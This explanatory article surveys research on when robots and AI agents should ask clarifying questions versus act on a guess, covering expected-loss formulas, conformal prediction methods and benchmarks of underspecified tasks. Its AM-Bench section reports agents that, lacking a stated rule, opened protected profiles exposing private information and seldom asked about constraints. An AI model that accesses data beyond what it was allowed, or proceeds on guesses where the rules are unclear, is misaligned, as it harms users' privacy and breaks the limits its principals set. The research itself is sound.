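| What the order leaves out | Do most users agree? | Is a mistake easy to notice and undo? | A sensible response |
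|---|---|---|---|
| Whether crumbs count as dirt | Yes | Yes | Assume they do |
| Whether to remove faint stains | No | Yes | Guess, then accept corrections |
| Whether to use bleach on marble | Yes | No | Assume it is forbidden |
| Whether old post is rubbish | No | No | Ask, or leave it alone |

Inference is weakest in the fourth row, because the prior contains little information about this family and nobody can retrieve a letter after the rubbish collection. The case in the second row could also belong in the fourth if the user never inspects the counters. A robot can weigh the likely harm of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of a question, but it needs a realistic estimate of how much users differ.

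A robot can also state its guess before it acts, for example by saying, "I'll wipe off the crumbs and any stains and leave the post where it is, unless you'd like something else." The user only has to reply if the guess is wrong, and correcting a specific guess may be easier than describing a standard from scratch. Jackson and Williams' robot did much the same when it said it assumed the user meant the plastic vase. For the first two rows of the table, a stated guess may well be as good as a question and less trouble.

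Asking a question and stating a guess differ most when nobody answers. A robot that has asked can wait, but one that has stated a guess goes ahead, even if the user has already left the room. People who do hear the guess may also accept it without much thought, as many participants in the iRoPro study did with the conditions the software proposed. A stated guess also doesn't include the robot's reasons, so an owner who hears "I'll give this room a quick clean" won't learn that the robot based this on their age. None of these studies directly compared stated guesses with questions, so it's unclear how often users would object in time.

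For a mistake that can't be undone, such as using bleach on marble, the robot should therefore treat silence as a no. In other cases, it can change the action so that the user can reverse it. For example, if the robot thinks the old post is rubbish, it can put the pile in a box by the door, tell the family where it is, and let them throw it away.

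## Deciding whether to ask, and which question

Whether a robot should ask if the user wants the counters disinfected depends on how likely it is to guess wrong, how bad a wrong guess would be, and how much the user minds the question.

### Weighing a question against a guess

In 1999, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz put these three things on one scale in a set of principles for software that offers help unprompted. Mutlu notes in a university lecture that Horvitz tested them in LookOut, an email assistant that decided when to help schedule a meeting. Such a program can't be sure what the user wants, so it works with a probability $p$ that the user has a particular goal. Knowt's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a set of study notes, gives Horvitz's formula for the expected utility of acting:

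$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(\text{act},\text{goal}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act},\text{no goal}).$$

Here $u$ is the utility of each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. A matching formula gives the value of doing nothing, and the program acts if $p$ is above the point where acting and doing nothing are equally good. Asking the user is a third option with its own utilities. It tends to be best when $p$ is intermediate, so two thresholds replace the single one, the lower between doing nothing and asking and the higher between asking and acting.

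A cleaning robot has to do something either way, so it is easier to count losses. Let $L(a,s)$ be the loss if the robot takes action $a$ when the user's standard is $s$, let $c$ be the cost of asking, and let $o$ be the user's answer. The robot should ask when

$$\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,s)] \;>\; c + \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,s)\mid o]\Big].$$

The left side is the expected loss from the best action the robot could take without help. The right side is the loss from asking the question plus any loss that remains after the answer.

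Suppose the user wants either a quick wipe or the counters disinfected, and $p$ is the probability of the second. A quick wipe costs 20 if the user wanted disinfection, because someone has just cut up raw chicken there. Disinfecting costs 4 if a quick wipe would have done. A question costs 2, and the answer is always right. The expected losses are $20p$ for a quick wipe, $4(1-p)$ for disinfecting and 2 for asking:

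| Probability $p$ that the user wants disinfection | Quick wipe | Disinfect | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 3.8 | 2 | Quick wipe |
| 0.2 | 4 | 3.2 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.3 | 6 | 2.8 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.6 | 12 | 1.6 | 2 | Disinfect |

Asking is better than a quick wipe when $20p > 2$, and better than disinfecting when $4(1-p) > 2$. The robot should therefore ask when $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.5. The range is lopsided because one mistake is much worse than the other. At $p = 0.6$ the robot is very unsure what the user wants, but it should disinfect without asking.

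The range also depends on when the robot would ask. Without asking, the robot's best action has an expected loss of at most 3.33, at $p = 1/6$. If the user is asleep upstairs and a question adds a loss of 4, the robot should not ask, whatever the value of $p$.

Unreliable answers shrink the range too. If the user misunderstands the question and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, a loss of $0.4 + 1.6p$ remains after asking. The robot should then ask only when $p$ is between about 0.13 and 0.29.

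### Should some questions be compulsory?

The rule can lead to the wrong decision if the robot's estimate of $p$ is wrong. Suppose the robot estimates $p$ at 0.05 when it is really 0.3. It calculates an expected loss of 1 for a quick wipe, which is less than the loss of 2 for asking, so it starts wiping without asking. The true expected loss is 6, but the robot can't detect the mistake from its own calculation.

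This is a good argument for designers to make certain questions compulsory, whatever the robot's estimate. In the example, an unnecessary question wastes 1 and a wrongly skipped one wastes 4. If the robot's estimate of 0.05 is right in most homes but the true figure is 0.3 in the rest, always asking is better once the rest make up more than a fifth of the total. Designers could check this by asking a sample of users what they had wanted when the robot was confident.

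Requiring a robot to ask makes most sense when it has no cautious, low-cost action to fall back on. High stakes alone are a weaker reason than they seem. If a wrong quick wipe cost 200, the robot should ask whenever $p$ is between 0.01 and 0.5, and few robots could tell a $p$ of 0.005 from one of 0.02. But the robot could also disinfect every time, which never costs more than 4, so asking saves at most 2. If both mistakes cost 200, asking could save as much as 98.

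Questions also add up. Asking about all five empty fields in the order to wipe the counters would add up to 10, or more if the user's patience runs out. A question is more worthwhile if the robot remembers the answer. At $p = 0.05$, a question about disinfection isn't worth asking for one job. But if the robot would otherwise repeat the same quick wipe every Saturday, for a user who never complains, it has an expected loss of 1 each time. By the third Saturday, it would have done better to ask once at the start.

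### KnowNo: acting only when one plan is left

Language models are often overconfident, so a robot can't simply use a model's stated confidence as $p$. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, correct for this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses a model's past performance to decide how many of its answers to keep. Their system, KnowNo, works like this:

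1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the user's instruction, and writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct. The probability it gives to each letter is its confidence in that option.
3. Beforehand, the researchers collect $N$ example scenarios and label the correct option in each. The *calibration score* of an example is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option, so a high score means that the model did badly.
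4. They choose an acceptable failure rate $\epsilon$, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$. This is the *quantile* $\hat q$.
5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least $1-\hat q$.
6. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the user to choose.

With 400 examples and a failure rate of 15%, $\hat q$ is the 341st-lowest score. A new scenario from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the old ones, so the chance that its score is no higher than $\hat q$ is at least 341 in 401, or 85%. In that case, the correct option is among those the robot keeps. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cutoff so that the 85% figure holds with 99% probability for the particular examples they collected.

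The guarantee doesn't require the model to be accurate or well calibrated. A bad model gets high calibration scores, which lower the threshold for keeping an option, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in a kitchen task, KnowNo still met its target of 85%, but it needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

In one simulated test, the robot had to move "a few" or "a handful of" blocks, and the user meant two or three. KnowNo asked for help in 79% of these trials, compared with 18% when the instruction only used an unusual word for an object or colour. In another test, a physical arm sorted three toy foods according to someone's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded 74% of the time, up from 38% without help, but it asked at least one question in 92% of trials.

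The guarantee applies to the average success rate over many scenarios like those in the calibration set. It assumes the scene description is right, the robot can carry out the chosen step, and the user answers correctly. Success could still be below 85% in a particular home or for a particular kind of order.

It also treats all mistakes alike. Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.8, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the model gives 0.85 to a quick wipe and 0.15 to disinfecting, the robot wipes without asking, although it would ask under the expected-loss rule. If the model gives 0.4 to wiping and 0.6 to disinfecting, the robot asks when it should disinfect without asking.

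#### A stopping point that isn't on the list

If a robot is told to wipe the counters, its model might well suggest wiping with the blue cloth, wiping with the sponge, clearing the toaster away first, or fetching the spray. All four are reasonable, but none specifies how clean the counters should be. The robot could then ask which cloth to use, or narrow the list to one step and start, without ever asking how clean is clean enough.

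The fifth option is meant to catch such cases, but whether it does depends on how people label the calibration examples. If they mark "wipe with the blue cloth" as correct, since wiping is what the user asked for, the robot can meet its guarantee and still stop too early every time. If they mark "an option not listed here" as correct whenever the standard is missing, the model will give the correct option low scores on those examples. This lowers the threshold for keeping an option, so the fifth option is kept more often in new scenarios. The method therefore relies on people to notice missing standards during calibration.

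The gap might also show up at the end of the job. KnowNo can plan one step at a time, and after a few strokes the options could include "wipe again" and "put the cloth away". If KnowNo keeps both, the robot can ask a good question, "Is this clean enough?" For this to work, the scene description would have to mention the remaining stains. Ren and colleagues did not test this kind of task.

### Consulting a second model before the user

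*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to translating English instructions into temporal logic. The system builds the formula piece by piece. At each step, it asks a language model several times for the next operator or basic fact, and uses the frequency of each suggestion as its confidence. This works even with commercial models whose probabilities are hidden.

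If more than one suggestion passes the cut-off, the system asks a second language model the same question and keeps only the suggestions that pass with both models. If several are left, it asks the user. If none are left, the translation stops.

In one experiment, the second model reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%. Sundarsingh and colleagues also report a setting in which 99% of translations were correct with a user intervention rate of 0.378%.

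Those figures are so low partly because the instructions already specified what the robot should do and in what order. One example is to pick up the red box and place it in storage. If $r$ means that the robot has picked up the box, $s$ that it is in the storage area and $d$ that it has put the box down, the formula is

$$\mathbf{F}\,(r \wedge \mathbf{F}\,(s \wedge d)).$$

A second model can help check whether the formula matches the sentence, but it has no more information than the first about how clean a particular user likes the counters. A correct translation only has to mean the same as the instruction, so an order without a time limit becomes a formula without one.

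### Telling an unclear order from an inability

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whatever the user chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop this assumption. Their robot generates ten possible motions and uses a learned simulator to predict the result of each. A vision-language model describes the results in words and judges which ones fit the order, with "none of the above" as an extra choice. Conformal prediction then determines which choices to keep:

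- If only one motion is left, the robot carries it out.
- If several choices are left, it asks the user a question.
- If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to take over the controls, and learns from the correction.

The robot would often be overconfident if the model judged the motions directly. In one example, the user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten motions put it in the right-hand hole. The model tends to accept these motions because most people are right-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it first list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then judge the motions against all of them. "None of the above" then gets some weight because the user might be left-handed.

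This partly solves the problem of the unlisted stopping point. A robot whose ten motions all end with the crumbs gone could still consider that the user might also want the stains removed. But the model must first generate that interpretation, and Yuan and colleagues tested only choices between two places.

Each task had 40 test cases, half of them with ambiguous orders. On two physical tasks, letting the calibrated robot ask questions raised success on ambiguous orders by 15 percentage points over an earlier system that used the model's judgement without calibration. The robot also needed less physical help. When it had to place a cup in one of two bins, people intervened in 6% of the steps on average, compared with 10% when a person watched throughout and stepped in at will. These figures count each question as one step of intervention, which favours a robot that asks a lot. Having the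 model reason step by step before judging didn't help, because it then found ambiguity nearly everywhere and asked almost every time.

### Learning when a question pays off

Instead of setting a cut-off, researchers can train a model to ask by rewarding it based on how the whole task turns out. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that a reward for success wasn't enough in practice, although in principle it should be, because useful questions lead to more success.

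In their task, Ask-to-Act, a simulated robot has to fetch one particular object, such as a green cup, from a house containing several similar ones. It can ask yes-or-no questions about the object's appearance, location or size. During training, a language model that knows which object the user wants works out which questions would help, and the robot earns a reward for each of those. It pays a penalty for every question beyond a set budget. Ramrakhya and colleagues compared this with simpler rewards:

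| What the training rewarded | Success in new homes | Success on new, harder ambiguities | Questions asked for each one needed, in new homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Reaching each subgoal | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 |
| Subgoals and useful questions | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 |

The robot rewarded only for completing the task never completed it and never asked anything. Fetching the right cup takes a long series of correct steps, so the robot probably never earned the reward by chance. Even the best version asked more than twice as many questions as it needed. Larger question budgets raised success further, so the designer who sets the budget decides how much to bother the user for each extra success.

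#### Comparing a question with carrying on

A question can come before a success without having caused it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, measure the difference directly. They take a half-finished conversation between a software agent and a simulated user and run it forward several times. In some runs, the agent first asks a chosen question, such as the user's budget. In the others, it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking something later. If $Q(h,z)$ is the average result after asking question $z$ at point $h$ in the conversation, and $V(h)$ is the average result of carrying on, the value of the question is

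$$g(h,z) = Q(h,z) - V(h).$$

A small model learns to predict $g$, and the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. This applies the expected-loss rule using measured results instead of invented losses. LHAW, a benchmark of underspecified tasks, reports a related figure, the gain per question. The agent also learns from these runs. A question becomes more useful as the agent gets better at using the answer, so the researchers keep remeasuring $g$. When they stopped updating the predictions early in training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

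CLEAT, using a language model with 4 billion parameters, had the highest average score in all ten test settings. It scored 63.7% on a travel-planning test, compared with 50.5% for the next best method, but led by less than one point on a test of telecom customer service. When information was missing, the agent gave the right final answer 48.4% of the time but cleared up every missing point only 34.9% of the time. An agent can therefore give the right answer while leaving part of the request unsettled, perhaps by guessing.

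The value of a question accounts for the user's time only if the benchmark includes a penalty for using it. The agent also chooses what to ask about from a fixed list, so it has the same weakness as a robot with a list of required fields.

#### Asking well without learning when to stop

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model on requests for pictures. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The model could question a simulated user who had the full description, and its reward was the share of hidden details that its final version included.

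The trained model recovered 78.2% of the hidden details when it could ask one question per detail, up from 27.7% before training. Without questions, it recovered 13.6%, about the same as the untrained model, so training had improved its questions and not its guesses.

The trained models were less good at deciding when they had asked enough. When free to stop, they usually asked fewer questions than there were hidden details, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when the number of questions was fixed. This is unsurprising, since the task or the user's patience had set the number of questions during training, and the models had never practised deciding when to stop.

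Pranav M R and colleagues then had 76 people describe a photograph to the model, which asked questions until the person chose to stop. With the trained model, the final pictures were closer to the photograph, and people answered 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9. Rounds took 440 seconds on average instead of 534. But each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total, and the number of questions alone understates their effort.

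The participants could also look at the photograph at any time, so every question had a definite answer. Someone who hasn't decided how clean the counters should be has no comparable reference.

### Choosing the question

A robot with room for one question can pick the one that removes the most uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If the possibilities have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, their entropy in bits is

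$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The *information gain* of a question is how much the user's answer is expected to reduce entropy. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) reports that Deits, Tellex and colleagues used this measure in 2013 to choose a robot's questions, and showed that uncertainty fell with each exchange.

Suppose a user asks for "the cleaner" and there are four bottles under the sink, all equally likely, so the entropy is 2 bits. Two are white, one is blue and one is green. All are the same size, and each has a different name on its label. Asking about size gains nothing. Asking about colour gains 1.5 bits, because half the time the answer will be "white", which leaves two bottles. Asking for the name gains the full 2 bits.

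People may not remember the name, though, so Terashima and colleagues had 1,200 people look at pictures of objects, close them, and rank the features by how memorable and useful they were. Text on the packaging ranked first for drinks, and colour ranked first for cups. Material and size ranked low for nearly everything. Their robot asks about the feature with the highest information gain and uses this ranking to break ties. If all four bottles had different colours, asking about either colour or name would gain 2 bits, and the robot would ask about whichever ranked higher.

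Terashima and colleagues tested single questions on scenes where one good question could identify the right object. Their method led to the right object 88.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a vision-language model that wrote its own questions and 73.7% for the same model limited to one feature of its choice. People also ranked the new method's questions as the easiest to answer. But the researchers did not test information gain without the memory ranking, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributed. Part of the advantage may have come from the wording. For a shelf of books, their method asked whether the user wanted the red, orange or white one, while the model limited to one feature asked only which colour.

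Information gain works well when every wrong object is equally unwelcome, but it can mislead a robot when some answers matter more than others. Suppose the robot thinks the user is equally likely to prefer either of two identical cloths, and that there is a 20% chance the user wants the counters disinfected. Asking about the cloth gains 1 bit, while asking about disinfecting gains only 0.72. Yet knowing the preferred cloth makes no difference to the result, while asking about disinfecting reduces the expected loss from 3.2 to 2, including the penalty for asking.

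Huang and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent must choose between two flights with the same airline. Asking when the user needs to arrive would help the agent choose, but asking which airline they prefer would only reveal something about the user. When the researchers used information gain instead of $g$ to guide CLEAT's training, scores on the airline and telecom tests were 3.3 and 2.0 points lower than with no guidance. A robot without probabilities can't calculate either measure, but it can still choose the question with the smallest maximum regret, as Zhang and colleagues' delivery robot did.

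### How often a coding agent asks

In 2026, Anthropic published data on its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex goals, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. Both rates rose with task complexity, but the rate of clarification requests rose faster. The comparison covers 500,000 interactive sessions, according to the caption that MarketNews reproduces.

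Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* lists the most common reasons Claude Code stopped: 35% of stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% were to gather diagnostic information, and 13% were to clarify a vague request. A stop to offer a choice may also involve a missing criterion, since the better approach can depend on how thorough the user wants the work to be.

These rates can't show whether the questions were worth asking, or how often the agent guessed when it should have asked. The interruptions offer a hint about the guessing, since people made 32% of them to supply missing technical context. The agent could presumably have asked for some of that context before it started, though some would have been hard to foresee.

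## Tests of agents given incomplete tasks

Usage data from an agent such as Claude Code does not record what its users wanted. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with fully specified tasks that agents can already do. They remove one piece of information or make it vague, then run the agents on both versions. The correct result stays the same, so any drop in success must come from the change in information. This comparison was not possible with RoboAbstention.

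Two large tests from 2026 work the same way as UnderSpecBench, and a third follows simulated users over many sessions. All of them use software agents, which handle files, spreadsheets, code and calendars. Many home robots use similar language models as planners, so they may well share the agents' tendency to proceed without asking.

The success rates of software agents in these tests won't carry over to robots. A software agent can often recover a missing file name by listing the folder, but a robot can't find out how clean the user wants the counters by searching the kitchen. The software tests mostly check for definite results, such as whether a file contains the right total, and rarely for an amount that grows as the work goes on. Researchers can also restore a folder and repeat a task thousands of times, which would be very hard with a dirty kitchen.

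### Unfinished work and broken rules

*AM-Bench*, from October 2026, has 48 tasks, such as setting folder permissions or transcribing audio. Each task has one complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The context covers the inputs and tools the agent needs, and the constraints cover which data it may open and which actions it may take.

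In one task, the agent has to count the lines in a text file. In the ambiguous-goal version, it is told to pick a suitable summary of the file. In the missing-goal version, it gets the file's name but no instruction about what to do with it.

The researchers combined five language models with four harnesses, the programs that run a model and give it tools. Each combination attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs in total. *Completion* means the agent produced the required result and followed the required steps. *Compliance* means it kept to the rules in the complete version, even if its own instructions left them out. A run counts as a success only if it passes both checks.

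| Problem with the instruction | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
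| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

On average, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points and compliance by about 5. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0. When the constraints were missing, the agents finished slightly more tasks than they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule.

The zero in the last row is partly due to how the researchers wrote the tasks. In one task, the agent must find meeting times. The complete version forbids opening protected profiles, and the description of the tool that opens them warns that doing so exposes private information. The missing-constraint version omits both the rule and the warning, and encourages the agent to use any validation material that looks useful. An agent that opens a protected profile is therefore doing roughly what its instructions suggest.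 The ambiguous versions are a fairer test of an unclear rule, and compliance on those was still below 50%.

Unclear context made the agents use about 60% more tokens, the units of text that models process, probably because they spent longer finding and comparing possible sources. Similarly, a robot given unclear context might open every cupboard looking for the right cloth.

Success on complete instructions did not reliably predict success on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when the instructions were complete, but they ranked fourth and fifth on average across the six incomplete versions.

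### What answers might have recovered

Nobody answered the agents' questions in *AM-Bench*. The researchers instead estimated what answers would have achieved by using the runs with complete instructions. Let $C$ be 1 if the agent asked a question in a run and 0 if it didn't, let $J$ be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let $F$ be the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The estimated result of the run is

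$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1-C)\,J + C\,F.$$

If the agent asks a question during a run, that run's result is replaced by the agent's average success rate on the complete version of the task. Otherwise the run keeps its actual result. Suppose an agent fails all three runs of a task with a missing goal but asks a question in one of them, and succeeds in two of its three runs of the complete version. The run with the question then counts as two thirds of a success, which raises the estimated success rate from 0% to 22%.

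By this method, answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing and from 25.0% to 31.6% when it was ambiguous. They would have added 7 to 10 percentage points when the context was unclear, but only about 3 when the constraints were unclear.

These estimates are optimistic about the effect of each answer. They assume that the user supplies everything that was missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. They leave out the time and tokens the conversation would take. They also leave out any rule the agent broke before it asked, such as by reading a private profile, which an answer can't undo. However, the agents might have asked more often if they had expected a reply, and one of the harnesses, Codex, ran in a non-interactive mode.

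Questions would have prevented few violations because the agents seldom asked when a rule was missing. They asked in only 4.2% of the failures that complete instructions could have prevented, compared with 37.0% when the goal was missing. An agent that hasn't been told about a rule still has a goal, the tools it needs and an obvious next step, so it has less reason to ask than an agent with no goal, which soon gets stuck. When a rule was missing and the agents did ask, answers would have turned an estimated 65% of those runs from failures into successes, compared with 76% when the goal was missing.

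Even an agent that gets stuck may not ask. GLM-5.3, running in Codex, left the task unfinished without breaking any rules in 112 of its runs with a missing goal, but it asked a question in only 55 of those.

As in UnderSpecBench, the harness (the software around the model) made a large difference. Agents running in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek v4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, so when a model appears to ask too little, its harness may be the reason.

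The researchers advise users to state the constraints first, then the result they want, then the inputs. If time or cost matters, they also suggest giving the agent a rule for when to stop searching. They didn't test this advice, but it fits the finding that agents are least likely to ask about constraints. Someone who can add only one sentence about the counters should probably use it on the bleach or the post.

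### Giving the agent someone to ask

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulated user who answered their questions. They made 285 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair. A language model picked out details that seemed important and hard to guess, then rewrote each instruction without one or two of them.

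The details were of four kinds: goals, constraints, inputs and context. Constraints include rules, thresholds, time limits and rounding. For example, a request for a list of top customers is missing a constraint if it doesn't say what counts as "top". Inputs are the files and data sources the agent needs, and context is background knowledge such as a company's jargon.

Pu and colleagues then ran agents on each incomplete task several times and sorted the tasks by what happened:

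- A gap is *outcome-critical* if every run fails.
- It is *divergent* if some runs succeed but the results vary.
- It is *benign* if every run reaches the same successful result, which means the agents can reliably fill the gap themselves.

This is a practical way to tell which gaps matter, but the answer depends on which agents are tested, because a gap that is outcome-critical for one agent could be benign for another that guesses better.

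The researchers also discarded tasks that still made sense with a detail removed but had a different answer. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users". Agents complete the shorter task consistently, and nothing in its wording suggests that anything is missing. Discarding such tasks makes the scoring cleaner, but it leaves out some of the gaps that are hardest to notice, which can include the one in "Wipe down the counters".

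A language model played the user, with access to the complete task and a list of the deleted details. The researchers warned the agents that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it, so the results show how well agents ask when told to, not how often they notice a gap by themselves.

The table gives the average success rates of the models tested. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts passed.

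| Benchmark | Complete task | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Questions helped most when the missing detail was outcome-critical. On those tasks in MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 14% to 70% when it could ask questions. On MCP-Atlas tasks with a deleted constraint, the five models succeeded 31% to 37% of the time without questions, and questions added 29 to 45 points. Some of these tasks were also missing a second detail, and the gains on the other two benchmarks were smaller or inconsistent. Still, the results are encouraging for tasks with unclear thresholds. An agent warned to look for gaps can ask what "top" means, whereas the agents in *AM-Bench*, which had no warning, rarely asked whether they could open a file.

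The agents usually fell short of their original success rates even though the user had every deleted detail. The agents' questions were often at fault. A language model used as a judge found that the agent had asked too little in about 26% of all runs with questions, and in 48% of those that failed. The most common fault was bundling several questions into one.

### Asking too much and too little

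Pu and colleagues measured the efficiency of an agent's questions by dividing the improvement in its success rate by the number of questions it asked. On MCP-Atlas, the results were:

| Model | Runs with a question | Gain in success (points) | Gain per question (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 31 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 32 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 26 | 0.16 |
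| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 32 | 0.07 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions over three attempts at each of 100 tasks and solved 32 more tasks, or about one for every six questions. GPT-5.2 also solved 32 more tasks but asked about 14 questions for each. The judge found unnecessary or excessive questions in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked anything, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The two Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little.

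Asking often helped on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and its success rate did not improve, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These figures show how widely models can vary in how often they ask, but they don't describe current models, because newer ones have since replaced all five.

A model with a high gain per question can also miss further gains by asking too rarely. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro gained the most per question of any model, 0.24 points, but it asked in only 18% of runs and gained 4.8 points overall. GPT-5.2 gained only 0.04 points per question but 6.5 points overall.

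Pu and colleagues used MCP-Atlas to test how much additional questions help. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about how busy the user was and measured how many of each task's checkpoints it passed. When told to interrupt only if a guess would lead to a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. With the usual prompt, it asked 62 more questions and gained another 6.6 points. When told that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 80 more questions but gained only another 2.3 points. One sentence about the user's availability therefore cut many of the less useful questions, along with some useful ones.

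### Vague wording or no wording

A vague phrase can mislead an agent more than a missing detail. In one of the office tasks, the user specifies a shade of sky blue for the header cells of a spreadsheet. Pu and colleagues either deleted the colour, leaving only an instruction to change the background, or replaced it with "a specific shade of blue". Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of all the candidate tasks from TheAgentCompany after deletions and 19.2% after vague replacements. The researchers suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads an agent to make a confident wrong assumption, while a deletion may let it recognise that something is missing.

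In *AM-Bench*, missing information did more harm than ambiguous information, whether it concerned the goal, the context or the constraints. This may be because the researchers removed more. A missing-goal version lacks the whole purpose of the task, while an ambiguous one still narrows it down. In LHAW, the agent loses one or two details either way, and the vague replacement gives it very little help in guessing them. LHAW also made this comparison with only one model and one benchmark.

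The two tests' results are more consistent on what makes an agent ask. In *AM-Bench*, agents asked more than twice as often about a missing goal as about an ambiguous one. The estimated success rate was lower for missing goals than for ambiguous ones without answers, but higher with them. Constraints showed no such pattern, and agents hardly ever asked about them, whether they were missing or ambiguous.

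A robot told to wipe the counters "until they're clean" might be less likely to ask about the standard than one told only to wipe them, because its completion field would no longer be empty. This is a guess, since neither test included an order like this.

### Remembering instead of asking again

An agent doesn't need to ask a question the user answered last week. *π-BENCH* (May 2026) tests whether agents use such earlier answers. It has five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, who each bring the agent 20 tasks in separate sessions. Each task starts with a short request and has hidden requirements, such as a file format the user chose in an earlier session.

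Each hidden requirement falls into one of three groups: the agent meets it without being told, the agent asks a specific question about it, or the agent does neither and the simulated user volunteers it. The *proactivity* score is the share of requirements in the first two groups. A separate *completeness* score measures how much of a checklist the finished work satisfies.

The nine models tested scored between 43.1% and 67.0% on proactivity and between 52.1% and 67.6% on completeness. They obtained only 8% to 12% of the hidden requirements by asking specific questions, while the user had to volunteer between 26% and 47%. On legal handover tasks, the models averaged 84.1% for completeness but 38.1% for proactivity. They could usually draft the document but left the user to point out missing materials and follow-up work.

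To measure the value of memory, the researchers took groups of linked tasks and gave three of the models only the last task in each group. Without the earlier sessions, proactivity fell by 9.5 points on average, but completeness fell by only 2.5. Completeness fell less because the simulated user volunteers whatever the agent has failed to discover. A person who has left the room wouldn't do that, so losing memory would probably do more damage in a real home.

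Some agents treated the new request as if it stood alone, even when a previous session contained what they needed. A household robot could make the opposite mistake and rely on an answer that is out of date. A user who wanted the counters disinfected while a child was ill may not want it done every Saturday afterwards. The robot could state the remembered standard before it starts, as it would state a guess.

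### When a program plays the user

The simulated users in LHAW and π-BENCH had the answers written into their prompts. Real users may misunderstand a question or have no answer yet. Two studies of customer-service agents compared simulated users with people on tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer across 165 tasks. The models were too cooperative, gave complete information early, and showed little real uncertainty. The researchers call this an "easy mode" that inflates agents' success. On their 100-point index of how closely a simulator resembles people, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. Even the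 human participants had an easier task than most users, because they were given written instructions specifying what to want.

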